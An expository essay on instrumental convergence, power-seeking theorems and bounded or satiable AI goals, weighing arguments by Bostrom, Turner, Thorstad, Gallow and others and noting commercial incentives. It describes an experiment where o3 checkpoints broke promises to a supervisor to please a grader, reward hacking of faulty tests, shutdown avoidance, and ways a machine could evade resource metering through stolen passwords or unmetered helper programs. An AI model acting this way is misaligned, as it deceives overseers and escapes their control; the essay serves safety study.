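# Whether the goals and resource use of advanced AI can be bounded, and how commercial incentives shape them

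## What a goal is, and what could be limited

The goal of an AI system is the outcome that its behaviour steers toward, such as a won chess game or a program that runs without errors. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a highly capable system can have a limited goal, meaning one that it can reach with a modest amount of money, computing power and time, and then stop. Some argue that capable pursuit of almost any goal creates demand for more of every resource. A second question is how the need for income affects the behaviour that AI companies train for and the instructions they give their systems. Both questions rest on ideas from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) and machine learning, and both are easy to muddle because people use "goal" to mean several different things.

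### Scores and choices

Decision theory represents a goal by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. An agent (anything that chooses actions) seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. So it multiplies the number of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

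EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's score.

*Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a talk Nate Soares gave at Google as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a robot goes to the supermarket for milk. Suppose that milk within ten minutes scores 10, milk later than that scores 8, and no milk scores 0. The short route crosses a busy road. The robot gets home in time with probability 0.7, and otherwise a lorry destroys it, so the expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The long route uses a footbridge and always takes more than ten minutes, but the robot gets the milk home with probability 0.95, so the expected score is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. The long route therefore has the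 higher expected score, although the best single outcome is only possible on the short one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that the theory does not require omniscience, because the probabilities are the agent's own estimates.

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that finding the best option is computationally intractable, so physical systems can only approximate maximizers. She imagines a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to hold the room at 68 degrees. Arguments about maximizers apply to a real system to the extent that it behaves like one, which is an empirical question.

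The milk robot's detour also illustrates an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The robot got no reward for staying intact, but it had to stay intact to fetch the milk. Money, computing power and continued operation would also help with a great many goals, an idea known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

Scores have to be based on something measurable, and because what people want often can't be measured, scores often rely on a proxy, such as a star rating, a test result or a profit figure. One way proxies go wrong is by rewarding the means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns reward for making progress toward a goal. It learns to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without ever reaching it.

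### Reward, instruction and pursued goal

People use the word "goal" for three different things that shape or describe what a modern language model does, none of which is a utility function written into the model. The reward is the number that a training process assigns to the model's outputs in order to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The instruction is the text that people give the finished model. The pursued goal is the outcome that the trained model's behaviour actually steers toward. When this differs from what the reward or the instruction would suggest, the pursued goal determines what happens.

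An AI system can learn to pursue a goal that differs from what it was rewarded for. In a well-known video game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe this case and a pneumonia classifier that, like the agent, scored well in training but had learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

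In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that such gaps are to be expected, because people misread what reward does. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot drops rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens the computations that led to the act, and those were mostly about rubbish. Nothing in the process requires the robot to start seeking button presses. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it. He later restricted the argument to model-free policy gradients, a family of training methods that adjust behaviour directly without relying on a learned model of the world. He also said that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how companies now build their systems. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay by someone who says they are not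 an alignment researcher, accepts most of this but objects that learning makes no sense without some quantity that it improves. It therefore keeps reward as a "success metric" and uses "target states" for what the learned behaviour aims at.

Several goals may fit the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three possibilities. A system might pursue reward itself. It might pursue a distant aim and collect reward to keep its influence once the company deploys it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives, each suited to some of the training tasks. All three can produce top scores. Where the reward is flawed, they can also outscore the goal the developer intended. For example, a model that writes correct code and also exploits faulty tests scores higher than one that only writes correct code.

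Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour), found a way to tell some of the candidates apart. They took checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained them further on invented documents. For one version, the documents described a grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, that rewards finishing the task, and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For another version, the documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both versions a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A checkpoint from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

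So with the same promise and the same task, the model behaved in opposite ways depending on what it believed about the score. This is some evidence against Turner's forecast that any values around reward would stay secondary, but it does not quite refute it. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and the trend varied from one test to another. The study's definition of reward-seeking also covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim.

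Instructions also shape an AI system's goals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks them by authority: fixed root rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override. (OpenAI calls the business a "developer", but the more common word is "operator", which leaves "developer" for the company that trains the model.) An assistant that sincerely tries to follow an instruction can still derive a more drastic goal from it than the user intended. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for AI agents, traces a system's goals to the training data, two kinds of reward training, the system prompt, the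 user's prompt and the environment, and concludes that no human will know those goals precisely.

The developer's commercial aim is a fourth thing, and it can influence the other three. The *Model Spec* lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among OpenAI's own objectives. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the company's objectives from the model's. OpenAI does not want models to autonomously pursue even the company's goal of benefiting humanity. The same post describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

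Stated intent is only part of what shapes a model's goals. Commercial incentives can enter the reward when a developer trains on user ratings because satisfied users keep paying. They can enter the instructions when an operator tells a model to sell, or gives it a profit mandate, an order to treat maximum profit as its objective. They can also affect the goal a model pursues without anyone writing it down. Developers test candidate models, change the training and release the versions they like, and *The behavioral selection model* counts those decisions among the pressures that determine which motivations survive. If sales influence which versions are released, they also influence which motivations survive.

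### Five kinds of limit

A person who asks for a "limited" AI system could mean any of the following.

- **The amount wanted.** Some finite result satisfies the goal completely, and nothing beyond it scores higher.
- **The effort spent.** The system does a reasonable job and stops, without searching for the extreme best.
- **The side effects.** The system leaves the rest of the world roughly as it would otherwise have been.
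- **The time span.** Only consequences up to some date count, or the system works only until then.
- **The permitted actions and resources.** The system uses only the tools, accounts, money and computing power that someone has authorized.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The standard example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, restates the story with a broomstick that maximizes expected utility, where an outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise.

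The broomstick floods the workshop even though its goal looks thoroughly limited. No outcome can score above 1, extra water earns nothing, the deadline is close, and the cauldron occupies a small part of one room. But the broomstick maximizes the *expected* score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full, and a careful reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1. The camera may be faulty, the memory of having filled the cauldron may be corrupt, or, as Soares adds, the cauldron may have a leak. If the probability is 0.999 and another bucket would raise it to 0.9991, pouring that bucket has the higher expected utility, and so does pouring the next one. The score has no penalty for pouring, because Mickey left out the dry floor and everything else he cares about. The limit on the amount and the deadline both hold here, but nothing limits effort or side effects.

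Arbital then keeps the same score but changes how the broomstick chooses a plan. The broomstick now accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which makes it a satisficer. This removes the pressure to find ever more laborious plans that score slightly higher, but the rule still permits them. A plan that floods the whole workshop also meets the threshold, and so does one that fills the cauldron on time and destroys the world after 1 pm, because the score ignores everything after that deadline.

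Small changes to the story illustrate the remaining combinations. If the broomstick is a maximizer limited to one bucket and one well, it can still flood the room by making enough authorized trips. If it is penalized for water on the floor, it may spend the rest of the morning remeasuring the water level, which is harmless but wasteful. If it is told to fetch as much water as possible, but is locked in an empty room with one full bucket and switched off after ten minutes, its goal has no upper limit, yet very little happens as long as the lock and the switch work.

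Arbital and Soares both note that a system whose overall goal is limited may contain subprocesses that are not limited, such as one that improves memory efficiency as far as it can. A designer who has limited the broomstick's task would still have to check the subprocesses.

### Limited computing power

Bounded rationality is a separate idea from the five items listed above. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who objected that economic theory assumed perfect decision-makers, while real ones have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian developed a precise, related concept for AI, the bounded-optimal agent, which runs the program that performs best on the machine it has. Their definition avoids an absurd result of older ones, which could count a chess program as rational even if it took 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move.

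All of this concerns how well an agent chooses, not what its goal is. A maximizing broomstick with a slow processor floods the workshop clumsily, and a faster processor makes it better at flooding because its goal has not changed. A shortage of computing power therefore restrains a system only until someone buys more. If the broomstick's goal and effort were limited, a faster processor would help it fill the cauldron sooner, and then it would stop.

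Limited computation is a reason to doubt that real systems will resemble the broomstick. Grace describes a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that reliably tidies a house. It has a goal in the loose sense, since its behaviour tends toward a tidy house, but it doesn't search for new and strange ways to get one, and nothing pushes it to become more like a maximizer. Whether companies will build such machines depends partly on what they can sell.

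A limit matters only if the people who build AI systems have a reason to adopt it, so limits and commercial incentives need to be considered together. Grace thinks the incentives both encourage and restrain goal-directedness. A goal-directed system is valuable because a customer can give it an objective and leave the strategy to the machine, and a system closer to a maximizer takes over more of the strategy. But a customer who cannot state exactly what he wants is poorly served by a machine that takes his words to extremes, and she observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle well short of maximization, but with more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale. If a product floods the customer's own workshop, he will complain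 or buy a different one. If the water runs into the neighbour's cellar instead, the seller may never hear of it and has less reason to pay for a limit that would have prevented it.

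## Why almost any goal might call for more resources

The idea that capable systems will tend to seek more resources, whatever their purpose, goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he pointed out that all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, and concluded that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in operation, keep their present goals, think better, and gain better technology and more resources, because each of these would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

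Bostrom combined this with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A superintelligent machine could have the sole goal of calculating more decimals of pi, and in many situations it would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats. Humans are both a possible threat and a source of matter.

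Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* tests the claim about resources against four goals that otherwise have almost nothing in common: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and building a civilization of happy beings across the galaxies. Even the agent pressing the button would need a fortress to protect it and stored energy to keep the fortress in repair. None of these agents wants matter or energy for its own sake. They want it as a means to their goals, just as a passenger usually buys a plane ticket to get to another city. So there is no separate desire for resources that a designer could remove to limit how much such a system uses.

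The full argument, from a harmless-sounding goal to harm, has four steps:

1. More money, computing power, energy and matter would help with most goals.
2. A sufficiently capable agent works this out.
3. It goes after them, unless something stops it or something else it cares about outweighs them.
4. What it takes is what people need.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone could believe that resources are useful for nearly any goal but that no machine will ever take ours.

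### Counting the goals that favour more options

Four examples can't establish a claim about most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove such a claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting options instead of resources.

A small case shows the idea. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it can choose among three rooms and will stay in the chosen one for good. If it goes right, it shuts down. That makes four possible end states, each with a reward that the robot knows and we don't. Suppose that the four rewards come independently from the same distribution, for example any number between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so that ties have no chance of happening. The best action is the one that leads to the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to hold it, and three of the four lie to the left:

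P(max(R₁, R₂, R₃) > R₄) = 3/4

Counting gives the same answer. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of those the largest number goes to one of the rooms.

The theorem uses "most" in this counting sense. For any reward function (a rule that gives each state a reward), the count covers every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the long-run outcomes available on one side include a copy of those on the other, meaning a set that matches them after some relabelling, and no other route leads to states on either side. Then at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. This holds for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an indefinitely long run. The 3/4 figure comes from the small case, and the theorem does not guarantee it in general.

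Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions and excluding the reward for the current state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms is worth 3/4 on average and the shutdown state 1/2, so going left, toward the rooms, also brings more power than shutting down. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even though the great majority look nothing like the game's actual score. A switched-off machine is in a similar position to the caught player, since it can never leave that state.

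All of these results assume an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. They present it as a conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. Even within the theory, seeking more power is not always the best choice. An appendix describes a small world in which the route to greater power is a detour and is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

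How the goals come about matters more than these technical limits. The theorem counts every reshuffling equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random, and the paper acknowledges that they usually try to specify good ones. A count of reward functions also isn't direct evidence about the goals that trained systems pursue. The paper's lead author argued in 2022, in the essay on reward described in the previous section, that training on a reward need not produce a system that aims at it.

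The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the counting argument fails even if its assumptions are granted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of connected states where the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the small case, there are twelve end states in total, and the best reward lies in Dreamland with probability 3/4. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, the machine would now do best under most goals by entering Dreamland and staying there.

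A defender of the theorem can accept this, which would mean there is an easy way to keep machines out of trouble, or object that any sensible agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that objection, but it abandons the argument from counting states. If adding eight idle states makes no difference to what an agent does, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is little reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

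Thorstad seems right about this. The number of outcomes on each side depends on how we divide the world into outcomes, and any division assumes something about which differences the agent cares about. A paperclip maximizer cares about the difference between a thousand paperclips and a million, but not about which sheep it is counting. But the theorem was supposed to work without relying on facts about what a particular kind of agent cares about.

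Thorstad also doubts that the reshuffled goals are real possibilities. A man might value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would be a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most reshufflings would make him a criminal of some kind. Nobody concludes from this that he came close to being a criminal. Thorstad expects a capable system with reasonably good training to be in a similar position. The comparison is reassuring only to someone who already believes that training will instil values about as reliably as upbringing does, and the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin is a small reason to doubt that it will.

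### What randomly drawn desires can predict

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. In *Instrumental Convergence?* he supposes that there will be a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether she is more likely to choose some kinds of option than others, which is a weaker test than asking whether she will probably choose them. He finds that Sia tends toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources.

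Whether it is rational for an AI to gather resources depends on its other options. If it wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first is irrational because it would delay the milk. Preferring to have more choices later is also different from wanting power in any ordinary sense, though the two may coincide in a particular decision.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He also imagines an agent with random goals, and he assumes that the random draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent choosing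 between them is more likely than not to pick the one with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, the agent will choose the situation with the larger set with probability 1.

Survival fits this fairly well, because a working machine can stay idle, as a broken one must, but can also act. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power fit less well, because they would have to help with everything. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, just as birthday candles are trivially useful if they cost nothing. Tarsney answers that his result has consequences for behaviour, because an agent that prefers the richer situation will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

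But in most real choices, one option is better for some goals and another is better for others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine with a 1/9 chance each. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes is certain to get one it likes if it rules out the tenth, but has only an 11/12 chance if it boosts a good one. An agent that wants a single outcome has a 1/4 chance of getting it by boosting it, but at most 1/9 by ruling out another. So we can't tell which power is worth more to an agent without knowing something about its goals, in this case how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

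Gallow and Tarsney agree more than they first appear to. Both find a real tendency in agents about which we know nothing, but conclude that it supports few predictions. Gallow adds that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone and call for more empirical work.

A newer reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026), drops the random draw and starts from a goal that takes some time to achieve. If people shut the system down before it has finished, it achieves less of that goal. This follows from the goal itself, without any survey of the alternatives. The reply avoids Gallow's objection, but it establishes only the direction of an incentive and not its strength, so the paper concedes that it makes no prediction. It also supports only a wish to keep running, which is much less than a wish for the world's resources.

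Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a different part of the thesis, its use of the word "promote". Sharadin restates Bostrom's argument in terms of reasons. In this version, an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the link between reasons and promotion but asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella full of holes, for example, does not promote staying dry. Some philosophers explain promotion in terms of probability, others in terms of how well an action fits a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's conclusion.

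An example from Arbital shows why the definition of "promotes" matters. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco makes you more likely to get there than staying at home does, but it only wastes money compared with buying a $400 ticket. Whether seizing resources promotes the calculation of pi also depends on what it is compared with.

The best reply is probably for Tarsney to drop the word "reasons" and define convergence by the choices that maximizers are likely to make. This answers Sharadin only for agents that behave like maximizers. The example of the $20,000 ticket is still a warning to everyone, because a plan to seize resources has to be better than the agent's other plans, not just better than doing nothing.

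### From useful to pursued

An agent can't pursue computing power as a means until it understands that it is a program and that programs like it get more done on more hardware. Arbital judged in 2016 that the machine learning of the time was well short of this understanding. That judgement is now ten years old, and the critics mostly dispute whether machines would act on the fact that money is useful, not whether they could recognise it.

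Bostrom's definition moves in a single sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Gallow and Thorstad both think that most of what the argument has to prove is hidden in that step. Gallow says that a billion pounds or dollars would help him with his own aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

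People have suggested to Gallow that the costs would be lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low has assumed something about her desires, despite insisting that we know nothing about them. His reply seems fair against an argument from total ignorance, but it is weaker against a specific worry about a machine with one narrow aim. Gallow cares about his evenings and Thorstad has a conscience, but the broomstick in the previous section had no such concerns, because its score counted only the cauldron.

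Much therefore depends on whether advanced systems will have other values that restrain them. Thorstad thinks that language models make this more likely. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in the whole human race in order to run trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He argues that a system with this much understanding doesn't need people to spell out every exception. But this is weak evidence, because a model gives up nothing by answering correctly about a hypothetical case, and a system may fully understand a moral objection without being guided by it. Tests in which models have real tools and real temptations provide more direct evidence, and a later section discusses them.

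Another objection is that advanced AI might not be a maximizer at all. The standard argument that it will be one relies on the risk of exploitation. For example, a system might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap until it held the fruit it started with and had less money. Developers will presumably get rid of such preferences. There is also a theorem that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions will behave as if it maximized expected utility. If violating any of these conditions left an agent open to exploitation, all competent systems would behave like maximizers.

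Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, goes through the conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** Its preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence.** If it prefers one option to another, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of something else.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C, provided that the chance of C is small enough.

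Nobody has shown that an agent can be exploited for violating continuity. An agent might refuse every gamble with any chance of some outcome C, however remote. It would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of C, another to escape a 1% risk, another for 0.1%, and so on. That may be strange, but the agent gets something for each penny, so it never faces a guaranteed loss. The argument that capable AI must behave like a maximizer relies on continuity, so it fails as it stands.

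This is less comforting than it sounds, because an agent that will make a fixed sacrifice to remove ever smaller risks behaves much like the broomstick that kept pouring to become slightly surer the cauldron was full. Such an agent could have even more use for resources than a maximizer, which would at some point find the sacrifice too large. Bales himself considers ways to repair the argument, and he suggests that asking what goals an AI is likely to develop will sometimes be more useful than modeling how it makes decisions.

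Katja Grace's doubt goes further, because her house-tidying machine runs on reflexes and could not discover that a bigger budget would help. One reply is that the argument doesn't require a perfect maximizer. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests on the weaker hypothesis that intelligent agents that plan strategically will by default have an incentive to gain and keep power, because it helps them pursue their objectives. Arbital describes a route that involves even less foresight. Programmers give a system more computing power, its results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour came before the upgrade. A system of reflexes could thus pick up a habit of acquiring hardware without reasoning about it.

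Grace's tidy house still seems possible despite the replies, but they imply that it depends on the machine's architecture. The argument applies to a machine that plans over long periods and can change its methods, even if its preferences break one of Bales's four conditions, but mostly not to a machine that only reacts.

### Whose resources

Many firms and people acquire resources every day in ways that benefit their neighbours, so anyone who claims that a system would cause harm by acquiring resources needs a further argument.

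Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model, which Bensinger (2015) summarises in *From the MIRI Blog*. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent wants certain regions to be in certain states, and it can extract resources from any region and use them elsewhere. If it is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region whenever the resources there are worth more to it than those it must use to extract them. Suppose a valley would yield ten units of energy and extracting them takes three. An agent that cares only about a distant factory gains seven units by stripping the valley, whether or not anyone lives there.

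The agent in this model trades and cooperates only while that gains it more than taking the goods by force or other means. The most direct way to make it leave people alone is to make its score depend on the state of the places where they live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult, and that readers who already found Omohundro convincing will think them trivial. Tarsney objects that the model assumes detailed rules about regions and how resources move between them, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. The model also gives little indication of how many resources extraction would use up when the inhabitants of the valley have lawyers, police and an army.

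A system can also take resources from people without seeking power. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true value of a state is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four quantities add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the robot to maximize revenue plus engagement quality.

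Suppose that no quantity can fall below zero and that the service starts with a diverse and contented community that earns very little. The numbers below are illustrative, and each row uses the whole limit of 100.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
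| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the robot's score and the true value both rise, and a designer who checked the results at the midpoint would be pleased. After that, the robot can only improve its score by taking attention away from diversity and well-being. Its score never falls, but the designer ends up worse off than before she switched the robot on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the process settles, it pushes every omitted quantity to its lowest possible value. The process can't have settled while one of them is still above its minimum, because the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed capacity for something on its list.

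They also work out when the damage has no limit. Consider the feasible states that keep the person at or above a given level of value. If those states form a bounded set for every such level, so that no quantity in them can rise or fall forever, then a robot with an incomplete objective will eventually push the person below any level, provided that the omitted quantities can fall far enough. If revenue could make up for lost well-being one for one without end, the set would be unbounded and the guarantee would disappear. But no amount of revenue makes up for a lack of things people need, such as food or air, so the condition looks plausible for those things.

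The robot in this model does harm because its objective and the omitted goods draw on the same limited supply. It doesn't resist shutdown or plan for its own survival, and it would not count as superintelligent. This makes the argument for harm stronger and easier to test than one based on randomly drawn goals. However, the model assumes that the robot's objective never changes and that the robot pursues it as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the objective can end up better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on badly specified objectives, cites their model among the works on limiting how hard a system optimizes.

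Agents that pursue resources can differ in how far they would go to get them. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that many kinds of agent would seek that much control. Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's thesis, even if true, shows only that they would pursue resources in a modest way, as he does with his salary. Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, points out that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

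People can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they will go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost anything. But when people want different things and won't give way, one of them can get the pizza he wants only if the others can't stop him.

Tarsney expects the argument to be strongest where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would find such power attractive, and because it includes all other kinds of power, the problem of comparing them mostly disappears. In a world with many strong rivals, where a grab for power is risky and costs the agent other things it values, convergence may be of little use in predicting what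 the agent will do. He also allows that, whether or not it has rivals, an agent that expects to do very well without more power has little to gain by seeking it. Whether a given system is in that position depends on how much better it could achieve its goal with more than a modest share of the world's resources.

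## Goals that can be fully satisfied

An open-ended goal can give a capable system a use for ever more resources. The natural remedy is to give the system a goal that can be fully satisfied, such as making exactly one pink car rather than as many as possible.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* tests this proposal with a utility function that scores an outcome 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The utility is bounded because no outcome can score above 1. The goal also looks satiable, meaning that some finite amount of resources can satisfy it completely, since a second pink car adds nothing to the score. But a maximizer would keep working to raise the probability that at least one car is pink, and would prefer to convert all reachable matter into pink cars if that raised the probability even slightly.

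Suppose a machine with R units of resources fails with probability 0.001/R. With one unit it succeeds with probability 0.999, with ten units 0.9999, and with a thousand 0.999999. Each additional unit helps less than the one before but still helps, so no value of R is enough. Arbital states the general condition that an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy). Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* about a machine that wants exactly a million paperclips and can always count them again.

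The formula assumes that more resources always reduce the chance of failure and that gathering them carries no risk, but these assumptions may not hold. Suppose seizing a power station brings a 1% risk that people switch the machine off before it has painted anything. The machine's chance of success after trying to seize the station is then at most 0.99, so it does better to keep to its one unit, which gives it a 0.999 chance. If the risk of being switched off is only 0.01%, it does better to seize the station. The ceiling therefore restrains this machine, but only from actions that are riskier than the job already was. Once the paint is dry, being switched off does very little to set back the machine's goal, so it can take more risks.

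### Charging for resources

A designer could also make the machine pay. Let every unit of resources cost 0.0000001 of utility:

Score(R) = 1 − 0.001/R − 0.0000001 × R

| Resources used (R) | Chance of failure | Total charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.9989999 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.999899 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.99998 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.999899 |
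| 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.9989999 |

One more unit lowers the chance of failure by about 0.001/R², which equals the charge when R is 100. Beyond that, the charge for another unit outweighs the added certainty, so the machine stops.

The limit on resource use depends on both the charge and the ceiling on the score. A pink car is worth at most 1 point, and the charge for 10 million units would cancel that point, so the machine will never use more than 10 million units, however low it estimates its chance of success. If every additional car scored another point and took fewer than 10 million units to make, the same charge would never stop the machine from making more.

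The exact stopping point is less certain. In this model it is √(0.001/charge), so halving consumption requires quadrupling the charge. A machine with ten times as much initial doubt will use about three times as many resources.

Measurement is the harder problem, because the charge applies only to what a meter records. A data centre can log processor hours and an accounts department can log payments, but these records would miss a favour the machine talks an employee into, a stranger's computer it reaches with a stolen password, or work done by a second program it wrote and released. If the meter records only one unit in a hundred, the effective charge per unit falls to a hundredth and the best amount rises from 100 units to 1,000. If the machine finds a useful source that nobody meters, the original problem returns in full.

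The machine also has a reason to break the meter. Its best honest score is 0.99998, so with a broken meter and unlimited resources it could gain almost 0.00002, roughly the charge for 200 units. A maximizer doesn't ignore a gain because it is small. A resource charge is therefore a sensible control on a system that can't evade the accounting, but a much weaker one on a system that can. Widening the charge to cover everything the machine affects turns it into a penalty on side effects, which has its own difficulties.

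### One preference is enough

Even a perfect meter would apply only to a machine that cares about nothing but a car, and training may well produce a machine with messier goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. The desire for oxygen can be satisfied, but the desire to make the world better mostly can't, so a person with both desires has insatiable preferences overall.

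They think an AI with many strange preferences would be in the same position. The output of one nuclear power plant might satisfy nearly all of them, but the AI would still want everything else for any preference that remained unsatisfied. The more complicated its preferences are, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. For example, if an AI had fifty preferences, each with an independent 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all fifty were satiable would be about 8%.

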